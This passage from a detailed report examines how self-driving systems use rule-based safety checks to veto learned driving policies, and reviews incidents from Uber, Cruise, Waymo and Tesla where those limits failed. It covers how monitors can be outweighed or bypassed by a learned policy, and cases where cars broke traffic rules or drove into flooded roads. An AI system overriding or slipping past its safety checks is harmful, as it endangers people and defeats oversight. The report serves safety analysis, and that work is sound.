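If a policy produces only one trajectory, rejecting it leaves the vehicle with nothing to follow. PlusAI's network, Reflex, generates a range of trajectories, so Guardrails can remove the unsafe ones and leave others. This works best if the trajectories fail for different reasons, since one error, such as overestimating grip on a wet road, could make them all unsafe. Ganguli and Saggu don't explain what the lorry does if Guardrails rejects every trajectory.

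Autoware includes a backup planner. Its selector collects the latest trajectories from all the planners, and a safety gate removes any that fail its checks on vehicle limits, map boundaries and traffic rules. A ranking then scores the rest on their risk level, which planner they came from and optional measures of quality, and the car follows the trajectory with the highest score. Autoware's list of the gate's built-in checks doesn't include collisions with other vehicles, so a trajectory that would hit a parked van might only get a lower score for risk instead of being removed.

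By default, Autoware's learned planner generates one trajectory at a time. If the gate rejects it, the car has to rely on a simple backup planner that follows the middle of the lane. But release 2.0.0 doesn't launch the selector, so a user who switches from the rule-based planner to the learned one gets trajectories that have not passed through the gate.

The Mercedes CLA has a complete second driving stack alongside its AI one, but public accounts differ on how the car chooses between them. In NVIDIA's diagram, safety guardrails send either a "Validated E2E Plan" or a "Fallback Plan" to the controls. TechInformed's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026) quotes NVIDIA's chief executive as saying that an evaluator makes the car "go back to a simpler, safer guardrail system" when confidence is low. According to NVIDIA's vice-president Sarah Tariq in RoboHorizon's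 *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), the car picks the safer and more comfortable of the two stacks' paths, which is usually the AI's.

These accounts lead to different outcomes when the end-to-end network is confident but wrong. For example, it might fail to recognise a trailer lying across the road and propose driving on at full speed. A switch that relied only on the network's confidence would leave the network in control. A classical stack that checked every trajectory would reject this one, provided its own perception had detected the trailer. If the car compared the two systems' paths on safety and comfort, the result would depend on the weights. With equal weights, a path that scores 0.90 for safety and 0.95 for comfort beats one that scores 0.98 and 0.60. The real software may combine these methods, for instance by rejecting unsafe plans before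 comparing the rest on comfort.

heise online's *On the road in the Mercedes CLA with Level 2++* describes an end-to-end model that proposes driving actions and a classical model that monitors them. Its test drive in a pre-production CLA gives some idea of what the monitor allows. In 45 minutes of San Francisco traffic, the car handled three situations imperfectly, though none became dangerous. It also drove a little too close to oncoming vehicles that were passing an obstruction. The gap may have been within the classical model's limits, or those limits may not have covered that situation.

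Mercedes' head of active safety, Christoph von Hugo, told heise online that the system had made the right decision 90% of the time in a test in Stuttgart, so the driver would have had to step in about once in every ten situations. Mercedes still had almost a year of development left, and in a Level 2 car the driver remains the last check. But NVIDIA describes a similar combination of stacks for a new Mercedes S-Class designed to be ready for Level 4. Without a driver, the fallback plan would have to finish the manoeuvre safely.

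### Learned judges and shared inputs

Waymo calls its AI-based validation layer a "hard backstop" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Some checks need only arithmetic, such as whether a trajectory requires more braking than the tyres can provide. Checking whether a trajectory would cut off a cyclist requires a prediction of where the cyclist will be in three seconds, which probably comes from a trained model.

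Waymo also calls the layer independent, but it isn't clear how independent it is. According to Waymo's 2025 description of the design, the decoder that generates the car's trajectories also produces signals for validating them. The layer may also use other information. If it relied mainly on those signals, it would protect better against a bad choice of trajectory than against the whole model missing a pedestrian.

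GM's guardrails can use the same detected objects and map as its trajectory generator, but the generator also receives the network's internal representations, which may contain information that never reaches the object list. Agarwal presents this as an advantage because the generator loses less information about the scene. However, the generator could then have better information than the guardrails that check it. If the internal representations contain a faint sign of a child behind a parked car but the object list doesn't include the child, the generator might propose moving sideways and the guardrails might reject the manoeuvre for passing too close to a car on the other side.

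NVIDIA's design appears to separate the two more fully, because its classical stack has its own perception, prediction and planning. NVIDIA claims redundancy across sensing, planning and execution. Self Driving Cars 360 describes the guardrails in NVIDIA's Halos safety system as deterministic and rule-based, and includes AEB among them. The same layer also contains perception software, so the fixed rules may still depend on a trained model's output. According to RoboHorizon, both stacks run on a single chip in the CLA, so a fault in that chip could affect both.

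It's less clear which network makes NVIDIA's proposals. NVIDIA states that its Alpamayo model runs on the end-to-end stack, but elsewhere describes the Alpamayo models as "cloud-side teacher models". A teacher is a large model that developers use to train a smaller one, called a student, so the car may run a student of Alpamayo. Waymo trains students because its teacher models are too big for a vehicle. Developers have to test the student separately, since it can make mistakes that its teacher doesn't.

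Mobileye has published the rules for a safety check, its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model, in much more detail than these companies have. But the published model doesn't show which component commands the brakes in a Mobileye car, and NVIDIA's published Safety Force Field doesn't show this for the CLA either.

### Tesla's driver as the final check

Tesla's supervised (Level 2) system, FSD, learned by imitating good human driving, according to *Article 39*, a Tesla filing in support of European approval. Tesla calls collision avoidance, safe distances and obedience to traffic signals "natural emergent properties" of that learning. That is, the car keeps its distance because training made this behaviour likely. Tesla does not describe a separate component that enforces a minimum gap, but it lists "context-aware system limits" among its safeguards, so FSD may have explicit limits of some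 kind.

In its filing, Tesla describes the supervising driver as an essential part of the design. It argues that its safety record also depends on driver monitoring, education, warnings and the driver's ability to take over, and that judging FSD only by its manoeuvres would be a mistake. A cabin camera monitors the driver, and the car also measures force on the steering wheel. If the driver stays inattentive, the warnings escalate to an order to take over, and the car then slows to a stop. Tesla has also asked for exemptions from several European limits on such systems.

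The driver has the same authority over FSD that a validation layer has over the driving policy in a Waymo. But a validation layer can reject a trajectory before the car follows it, while a driver usually notices a mistake only when the car starts to make it.

The filing covers only the supervised version of Tesla's system, so its safety argument doesn't carry over to the driverless robotaxis (Level 4). With nobody in the driver's seat, a separate check or a remote operator would have to notice a bad trajectory and stop the car in time. If the operator's video arrived a second late, a car travelling at 15 m/s would be 15 metres further on than it appeared.

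### Can emergency braking overrule FSD?

Tesla's automatic emergency braking (AEB) stays active while Full Self-Driving (FSD) is driving. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which closed an investigation of 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022, confirms that AEB in those cars monitors the road whether or not Autopilot or FSD is engaged. AEB also brakes while FSD is driving. Tesla's North American tables for January to October 2025 list 67,434 AEB activations in cars driving with FSD on its newer hardware, or about one every 28,000 miles.

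In a complaint to NHTSA, reproduced in vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11705810* (2025), an owner reports that a 2026 Tesla Model Y driving with FSD on a residential street at night braked abruptly for no visible reason. The owner says Tesla reviewed the data and confirmed that automatic emergency braking (AEB) had activated while FSD was on. Nobody has independently verified the complaint. If it is accurate, AEB can stop a car that FSD would have kept moving, although in this case the stop was apparently unnecessary.

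The activation count alone doesn't establish that AEB overruled FSD, because FSD may already have been braking. Tesla's owner's manual also leaves the order of priority unclear. *Collision Avoidance Assist*, the relevant chapter for the Model S, explains that AEB releases the brakes if "you" turn the wheel sharply or accelerate hard. A human driver can therefore overrule the emergency brake, but the chapter doesn't specify whether steering or acceleration commands from FSD have the same effect.

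If steering by Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) can cancel automatic emergency braking (AEB), the learned policy could override AEB by swerving. Ignoring FSD's steering could cause a different problem, because braking and turning share the tyres' grip. On a road where the tyres can provide 8 m/s² in total, braking at 6 m/s² leaves about 5.3 m/s² for turning, and braking at 8 m/s² leaves none. AEB could then prevent FSD from steering round an obstacle that the car was too close to avoid by braking.

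AEB also does much less than a full safety layer. Tesla describes it as reducing the severity of a crash, not avoiding one. It works between about 3 and 124 mph and doesn't enforce a following distance or stop the car at a red light. It turns on every time the car starts, but the driver can turn it off for that drive.

People can easily mistake FSD's own braking for AEB. NHTSA investigated cars that suddenly slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds with nothing ahead. It treated this braking as separate from AEB because it happened only when Autopilot, FSD or cruise control was engaged. Drivers typically overrode it by pressing the accelerator. NHTSA found no collisions and closed the case in June 2026, when complaints had fallen from 45 in 2024 to 3 so far in 2026. It added that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

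In September 2026, Tesla gave the learned policy an emergency role. According to release notes for version 14.3.9, quoted in Gear Live's *Tesla's FSD Can Now Take the Wheel While You're the One Driving* (2026), FSD can take over from a human driver when a collision is imminent and automatic emergency braking "may not be enough". It may also take over if the driver is heavily distracted or has switched FSD off by accident.

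Steering can sometimes avoid a crash that braking can't. A car travelling at 30 m/s needs about 56 metres to stop at 8 m/s². If it accelerates sideways at 4 m/s², it can move 2 metres to one side in a second, while travelling 30 metres forward. It then has to straighten up, and the space beside the obstacle has to be empty. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving can now take over manual driving* points out that a false alarm is more dangerous when the car steers than when it only brakes. Tesla had not explained how the software chooses between steering and braking, or whether drivers could turn the takeover feature off. When the software takes over, the learned policy supplies the emergency response, so any limits on that response would have to come from outside the policy.

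### What Tesla's AEB figures measure

Tesla reports 74 to 84% fewer AEB activations with FSD than in manual driving. The comparison covers North America in 2025 and uses manually driven Teslas that also have AEB. These are the rates per million miles in Tesla's filing, with the reductions they imply:

| Type of road | With FSD | Manual driving | Fewer with FSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 30.9 | 118.6 | 74% |
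| Arterial roads | 34.4 | 176.0 | 80% |
| Urban collector roads | 44.1 | 231.2 | 81% |
| Local streets | 55.9 | 343.8 | 84% |

Tesla separates the results by road type because drivers use FSD more on highways. But it acknowledges that it could not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or driving difficulty. Drivers choose when to use FSD, so they may switch it off when conditions get hard. Tesla therefore describes the results as associations, not as proof that FSD caused the reduction.

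An invented example shows how much the choice of driving conditions could matter. If AEB activates 100 times per million miles in easy conditions and 400 times in hard ones, manual driving with 30% of its miles in hard conditions averages 190 activations per million miles. If FSD drives as well as people do but covers only 5% of its miles in hard conditions, it averages 115, about 40% fewer. Even if drivers never used FSD in hard conditions, it would average 100, only 47% fewer. With these numbers, the choice of conditions could explain much of Tesla's result but not all.

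The supervising driver also affects the count, because someone who sees the car approaching a stopped van too fast will often brake before AEB activates. The count further depends on whether Tesla classifies an activation just after a takeover as FSD or as manual driving.

Tesla's European test data reduce this problem, because the company trained its operators to intervene as little as possible. The operators had far fewer AEB activations than ordinary manual drivers on three of the four road types. On local streets, however, AEB activated 37 times in about 54,000 miles, or 683 times per million miles, compared with 654 for manual driving. Tesla notes that the sample was small and that the software changed during the tests. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 481 to 941 per million miles.

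The European rate of AEB activations on local streets was about 12 times the rate for FSD customers in North America. European streets account for some of the gap, since manual drivers there also had nearly twice as many activations. Differences in test routes and software versions may account for more. The gap is also consistent with North American customers often taking over before AEB was needed.

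These figures don't show which component would prevail if the two conflicted. AEB would activate rarely if the policy seldom came close to a collision, but also if the policy could block it. To distinguish these explanations, investigators would need to compare FSD's command, AEB's request and the actual brake pressure at the same moment. The 67,434 activations in Tesla's tables would be good cases to examine, especially those where FSD was still accelerating when AEB requested braking.

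### The dispute over end-to-end driving

Waymo argues that a jointly trained network isn't safe enough on its own. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice-president of onboard software, said that pure end-to-end systems were "not able to meet our safety bar" at the company's scale. Scale matters because a small test fleet might never encounter an error that occurs once every 10 million miles, while a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would encounter it about every two and a half weeks.

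Thirumalai also argued that even the largest AI models hallucinate, and that a car can't reload and try again. This is a good reason to check a policy's proposals, but it also applies to a learned validation layer. Neither the interview nor Waymo's accompanying post includes the test results behind the company's conclusion. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends would favour Waymo because of its long head start.

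Tesla argues the opposite. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* summarises a post by Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving software. When the network drives badly, training adjusts every part of it, from the steering commands back to the processing of camera images, so each part learns whatever improves the driving. In a conventional system, engineers might train the perception software to draw accurate boxes round objects, even if the planner needs something else. Ganguli and Saggu add that if perception fails to label a half-hidden pedestrian, a separate planner may receive no information about that person.

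Elluswamy also argues that human driving teaches judgements that engineers would struggle to write as rules, such as whether to enter an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. In its European filing, Tesla complains that existing rules prevent FSD from taking actions it has learned are safe. Human driving also teaches bad habits, such as rolling stops, so someone must still decide which human judgements a car should copy.

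The companies disagree less about training than their statements suggest, and mainly about whether a separate component should be able to veto the trained network. Waymo also trains its driving model end to end, and PlusAI rejects the old chain of separate modules but still checks Reflex with Guardrails. A veto can prevent a useful manoeuvre. In Elluswamy's puddle example, a check that treated the centre line as a hard limit would keep the car behind the water.

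Agarwal thinks that adding guardrails to an end-to-end network makes it safer but still leaves engineers unable to see why it made a bad proposal. If a car brakes for no reason, a readable list of detected objects lets them check whether the network detected an obstacle that wasn't there. This argument supports GM's own design and is more about finding and fixing faults than preventing a particular crash.

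Crash figures don't settle the matter either, because they don't isolate the effect of a separate check. Tesla reports 40 to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road, but FSD had the help of a supervising driver. Waymo's lower crash rates come from cars that also have lidar, radar and detailed maps. The SafetyNet experiment did isolate that effect, and its rule-based layer prevented 95% of simulated collisions, but its learned policy was far worse than the ones that now drive on public roads.

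As the driving policy improves, false alarms make up a larger share of the safety check's interventions, so the check becomes harder to justify to passengers. But even if the policy proposed something dangerous only once every million miles, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would still produce about four dangerous proposals a week.

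## What happened when safety controls failed to stop a car?

A few crashes and traffic violations have enough public documentation to compare with the six ways a limit can fail to constrain a car. The quality of the evidence varies greatly. Government investigators had detailed recordings from a fatal crash in 2018, while some recent allegations rest on a few seconds of video.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

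On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was a prototype meant to drive itself along a mapped route while an operator behind the wheel watched for mistakes. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash, and the timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

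| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified the woman | Where it expected her to go | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No prediction | No response |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Nowhere | No response |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | about 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane | No response |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | No response |
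| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere | Planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Recognised an emergency and withheld braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Operator took the wheel |

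The sensors first detected the woman when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. Braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it in about 28 metres. The table shows a slight loss of speed because the car was slowing for a planned right turn, not because it was reacting to her.

The software predicted an object's movement partly from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's classification. Each time it reclassified the woman, it therefore treated her as a new object with no history. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to expect jaywalkers.

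#### The one-second delay

Uber had built a delay into the car's emergency braking, which accounts of the crash often mention, but the car would not have braked hard after the delay either.

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if it required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber intended this delay, which the NTSB calls "action suppression", to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. The operator could take over during that second, but no alert prompted her to do so.

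After that second, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that if only the delay had been removed, the car would still have hit the woman, at about 35 mph instead of 39. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. If it had started braking then but kept to the 5 m/s³ limit, it would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s².

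Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road. If it had braked that hard, allowing 0.2 seconds for the brakes to respond, the impact speed would have been about 14 mph. The car might even have missed the pedestrian, because she was still walking.

#### The disabled factory brake

The second common account is that Uber had disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking (AEB). The NTSB confirms that the system was off when Uber's software was driving, but it worked normally when a person drove.

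Uber and Volvo gave two reasons for considering the systems incompatible. The systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misinterpret each other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for which system should prevail if both sent braking commands. Tesla's manual leaves the same question open for AEB and FSD.

Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movements. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. It avoided the collision in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

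The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The NTSB also says the system could respond to pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling slightly faster. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario at the same speed with a real XC90 and a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

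Uber fixed the incompatibility before it resumed testing in December 2018. It changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would have priority in which circumstances. It also removed the one-second delay, allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and let braking build up faster, at up to 20 m/s³. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

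#### The operator, and the verdict

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She was streaming a television show, according to phone records. She looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

The National Transportation Safety Board also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. Some months before the crash, the company had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras that could show whether operators were paying attention, but rarely checked the recordings.

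Of the six failures, the crash most clearly shows a loosened limit, because people had switched off one emergency brake and restricted the other. It also shows a coverage gap, because the system made no provision for jaywalkers, and a common-cause failure, because the emergency response relied on the same faulty predictions as ordinary driving. When the car finally detected the danger, its own rules kept it from braking. Nothing in the report suggests that a learned policy overrode a check that was commanding the car to stop.

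### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the impact threw her into the path of a Level 4 driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which included a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the two firms' timelines and drew safety lessons that were outside the investigators' scope.

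#### Before the impact

The woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. As she walked across the taxi's lane, the taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a machine-learning model correctly predicted that she would be out of the way when the taxi arrived. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to take care around pedestrians in a crosswalk, including by slowing down, and that the taxi may have broken this rule. The higher speed also left less time to react to anything unexpected.

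She then stopped in the Nissan's lane, with oncoming traffic in front of her. The taxi's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but the planner checked only whether either would enter the taxi's path. That check left a gap, because a crash in the next lane can easily send a person or a car into the taxi's lane.

The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. She landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact, and Exponent calculated that braking at that moment would have just avoided contact. Cruise's "collision checker" predicted a collision 0.41 seconds before impact, and the brake command followed at 0.25 seconds. The checker worked, but by then braking could no longer prevent the impact. The taxi slowed by only 0.5 mph before hitting her at 18.6 mph.

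Exponent concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the taxi had reacted to the Nissan's crash. This is hard to reconcile with its own figures. At 17.6 mph, a car that takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s² stops in just over 8 metres. The taxi travelled more than 20 metres between the two impacts. Exponent's claim that most human drivers would also have hit the pedestrian is more plausible, because Exponent assumes they need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night.

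#### The fallback that dragged her

The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after first touching the woman, and started moving again about a twentieth of a second later. Exponent traced this second movement through several steps:

1. The taxi's collision detection system used the latest object-tracking data to work out where the impact had occurred. The woman was lying too close to the front of the car for the lidar to see much more than one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane.
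2. The system concluded that the taxi had hit something with its side, and rated the collision as less severe than a frontal one.
3. For this kind of collision, the programmed response was to stop in the outermost lane, out of traffic. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, after which the taxi would have stayed where it was.
4. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrongly labelled. It therefore moved off to find an acceptable place to stop.

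A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. The taxi reached 7.7 mph before a much simpler signal stopped it. The woman's body was making one wheel turn differently from the others, and the software treated this as a fault that required an immediate stop. Without that fault, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

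The taxi carried out its fallback as programmed, with no component overriding another, and the fallback injured the woman further. The main cause was a common-cause failure, in which the system that chose the fallback relied on the same tracking that had lost her before the impact. Exponent found no evidence of hardware or software faults, so this was a weakness in the design.

Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until the location of every nearby pedestrian is known, including any under the car. Cruise's remote staff connected within about five seconds, but the taxi was already moving. Koopman suggests that public criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets may have encouraged Cruise to clear the lane so quickly, in which case an attempt to avoid excessive caution made the car's fallback more dangerous.

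Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 copies of the driving software. The company estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It changed the software so that the taxi would have stayed still in the same situation.

The recall dealt only with what the taxi does after a collision. NHTSA had been investigating how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians in general, after two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Cruise blacked out most of Exponent's description of the planner, so readers can't tell whether it had any rule about slowing down for someone in a crosswalk. The planner may have had no such rule, or it may have treated the rule as a soft constraint that the benefit of making progress outweighed.

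### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's driverless taxis (Level 4) have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. Waymo recalled more than 2,800 vehicles and said a software update, which it had finished installing by November 2025, solved the problem.

The update apparently did not solve the problem. NHTSA found that most of the known incidents seemed to have happened after Waymo finished installing it (Hawkins, 2026, *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles*). In November 2026, the regulator was reviewing whether the recall had worked.

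The timing of the incidents doesn't show whether the update helped. Waymo's fleet was growing, and people may have started reporting incidents more often once they knew about the problem. If the number of encounters with school buses tripled and the failure rate fell by half, there would still be 50% more incidents than before. But a recall is supposed to remove a defect, and the continued violations suggest that this one didn't remove it completely.

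The public record doesn't establish the cause. The taxis may have failed to recognise the buses or their lights, in which case the validation layer may have had the same wrong information. The layer's rule may also have missed certain road layouts, or the limit may have been a penalty that the planner could outweigh. Each explanation requires a different repair, because better perception wouldn't close a gap in the rule, and a stricter rule wouldn't help if the taxis didn't detect the flashing lights.

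In April 2026, an empty Waymo approached a flooded section of road in San Antonio. Waymo says the car detected the water and identified it as possibly too deep. The car slowed down but still drove in.

The flooding incident looks more like an outweighed limit than the school-bus incidents do. The car had the relevant information and slowed down as if the water called only for caution. The incident could also have been a coverage gap, if the software had a rule to slow down for water but none to stop. Waymo stopped serving many of the roads with the highest flood risk while it worked on a fix.

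Construction zones caused similar trouble. Hawkins reports at least 13 cases in five weeks in which Waymos drove into closed freeway construction zones.

### Tesla FSD and traffic law

Drivers using FSD, Tesla's supervised (Level 2) system, are responsible for stopping it from breaking traffic law. On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation, PE25012, into whether FSD breaks traffic law and whether it gives drivers enough warning to intervene. Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time turning over its FSD traffic violation* (2026) reports that the investigation covered 58 incidents and about 2.88 million cars when it opened.

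By December there were 80 reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) lists 62 complaints, 14 reports that companies must file about certain crashes, and 4 media reports. They describe three main kinds of violation:

- driving into an intersection on a red light, or trying to
- entering lanes meant for oncoming traffic, or trying to turn into a road past a wrong-way sign
- using the wrong lane at an intersection, such as going straight on from a turn-only lane.

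NHTSA's questions also cover violations at railway crossings.

NHTSA says only that the 80 reports "may relate" to the alleged defect, and most are complaints that the agency had yet to check against vehicle data. Electrek overstates the evidence by calling them "documented violations". The rise from 58 to 80 is also an increase of 38%, not the 60% that Electrek reports. Publicity about the investigation may have prompted some of the new complaints, so the increase doesn't show that FSD was getting worse.

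#### The data that could explain the violations

In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for information that could distinguish between the possible causes. For each crash, Tesla must provide a timeline that begins 30 seconds before the first violation. It must include how FSD classified the traffic light, whether that classification was correct, what FSD planned to do, what the screen showed the driver, and what the driver did.

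If a car drives through a red light because FSD classified it as green, the failure was in perception, and any check that relied on the same classification would have missed it too. If FSD classified the light as red but still planned to continue, either no limit applied or something outweighed the limit. NHTSA asks about conflicts between what the car shows the driver and what it plans to do. A driver who sees a red light on the screen would reasonably expect the car to stop.

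NHTSA's letter asks for 33 details about each incident, including the software and map versions, but not for the driving profile the driver had chosen. Without that detail, the agency may not be able to tell whether an assertive setting such as "Mad Max" made violations more likely.

Tesla's original deadline was 19 January 2026. A week before that, Tesla said it still had 8,313 records to review by hand and could process about 300 a day. NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 February, then gave Tesla until 9 March to hand over video, crash-recorder files and other vehicle data.

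At the time of the second extension, the case was still a preliminary evaluation. The investigation of FSD's crashes in poor visibility (EA26002) has since reached a later stage than that. NHTSA had not established that FSD has a defect, or published data showing why the cars broke the rules. The reports are therefore not enough to determine which limit failed, though they do show that driver supervision did not prevent every violation.

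### Two recent observations

NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns Tesla's driverless robotaxis (Level 4), not supervised FSD. In September 2026, a petitioner alleged that these cars exceed the lower school-zone speed limit when it is in force. NHTSA opened a file on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition and investigate.

The NHTSA file covers about 1,000 vehicles and lists no crashes or injuries. Its evidence is three links to social media videos. Even if the videos show speeding, they can't show why it happened. A school-zone limit often applies only at certain times or when lights are flashing, so a robotaxi could detect the normal limit but miss the temporary one. It could also detect the lower limit and exceed it anyway.

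The other observation comes from a November 2026 video of a Waymo (Level 4) on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The highway patrol was trying to break up the traffic, which officers usually do by driving ahead of the other cars to hold them back. Maxwell reports that the Waymo appeared to try to pass the patrol cars and at one point turned on its indicator.

The indicator suggests a planned lane change. The software may have treated the patrol cars as slow vehicles to overtake, which would mean that its rules did not cover this kind of police operation or that it failed to recognise one. This is a guess based on one video. Only the Waymo's own data would show whether the validation layer approved the manoeuvre or intervened and kept the car from completing it.

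### What case reports can show

Different failures look the same from outside, so identifying which one occurred depends on records from inside the car. The most complete records were in the Uber case, where NTSB had the car's classifications, predictions and planned actions for each moment. In the Cruise case, the public has an analysis that the company paid for and partly blacked out. Koopman recommends assuming that it presents Cruise as favourably as possible. Electrek reports that Tesla withholds all descriptions of its robotaxi crashes as confidential business information.

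Early accounts of a crash can leave out the most important part. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA did not mention that its taxi had dragged the woman, although more than 100 employees knew by the morning after the crash. Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. But anyone who relied on those reports would have concluded that the taxi hit someone it could hardly have avoided, and would not have learned about the fallback.

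Case reports also leave out a safety layer's successes. Suppose one car's driving policy proposes 1,000 dangerous actions and its safety layer blocks 999 of them. Another company's car has no safety layer, and its policy proposes one dangerous action. Each car crashes once, so the two designs seem equally safe, although the first has a much more dangerous policy and an excellent safety layer. Only the companies' intervention records would show the difference.

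Investigators look most closely at crashes that cause serious injuries, so harmless failures are the least likely to become known. If a driving policy bypassed its safety layer on an empty road without crashing, there would be no crash report. The company might find the bypass in its logs, but it would not necessarily publish it.

None of these public cases documents a learned policy's command taking effect after a safety layer rejected it. The Uber data rule this out for that crash, because the emergency function withheld hard braking by design and the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was off. Cruise's published analysis attributes the dragging to a fallback that the software chose itself. The public evidence on the Waymo and Tesla incidents doesn't show whether a safety check was running or what it decided, so it can neither confirm nor rule out an override.

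## Who may loosen the limits, and how far?

A company can loosen a limit with a software update, a driver through a menu setting, and a regulator by granting an exemption. The learned policy then doesn't need to override the limit, because people have already loosened it. Most of the public examples come from Tesla's FSD, a supervised (Level 2) system.

### The rolling stop

Until early 2022, test versions of FSD could deliberately roll through some stop signs. According to Tesla's recall report to NHTSA, the car had to be travelling at no more than 5.6 mph towards a junction where every approach had a stop sign and a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The software also had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Drivers could choose between three driving profiles, and the descriptions of two of them mentioned rolling stops.

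After NHTSA objected that failing to stop could increase the risk of a crash, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and disabled the feature with an update. Not Tesla App's *Tesla FSD Beta* attributes the change to NHTSA in its title.

Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, and the physical risk at an empty junction was small. A car at 5.6 mph that responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² stops in about 1.6 metres. But the exception required the car to judge correctly that nobody was coming, whereas a car that always stops only has to recognise the sign. If the car misses a cyclist and rolls through, it also loses the extra second or two at the stop in which it might have noticed her.

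The feature's crash record alone gave NHTSA no reason to act, but the agency could act because it treated breaking a traffic rule as a safety defect in itself.

### "Mad Max"

In October 2025, Tesla added a "Mad Max" profile to FSD in the United States. According to the release notes, it drives faster and changes lanes more often than Hurry, the next most assertive profile. Magid, in *Tesla's FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, describes it as ignoring speed limits and reportedly driving at up to 85 mph while weaving between lanes. Magid owns a Tesla but had deliberately avoided trying the profile, so this account is second-hand.

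NHTSA asked Tesla for more information and said the human driver remained fully responsible for obeying traffic law. It had opened its wider investigation of FSD's traffic violations earlier that month. Tesla kept offering the profile, and Claims Journal (2026) still listed it among the American driving modes in June 2026.

At about the same time, Tesla drivers lost the ability to set exactly how far their cars could exceed the speed limit. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, in an older version of the owner's manual, describes a choice of profiles and a separate setting for the maximum percentage above the detected limit. Electrek reports that version 14 replaced this percentage with fixed profiles, from Sloth, which drives below the limit, to Mad Max.

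Anyone can check a numerical limit. If the speed limit is 65 mph and the driver allows 10% more, the car should never exceed 71.5 mph. A driving profile such as "Hurry" changes several behaviours at once, and its name gives no maximum for any of them. If the profile is an input to the learned policy, its effect on speed is also learned, so engineers have to measure it by testing. Fixed limits may apply in every profile, but the driver can't tell from the menu whether they do.

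### What Tesla asked European regulators to relax

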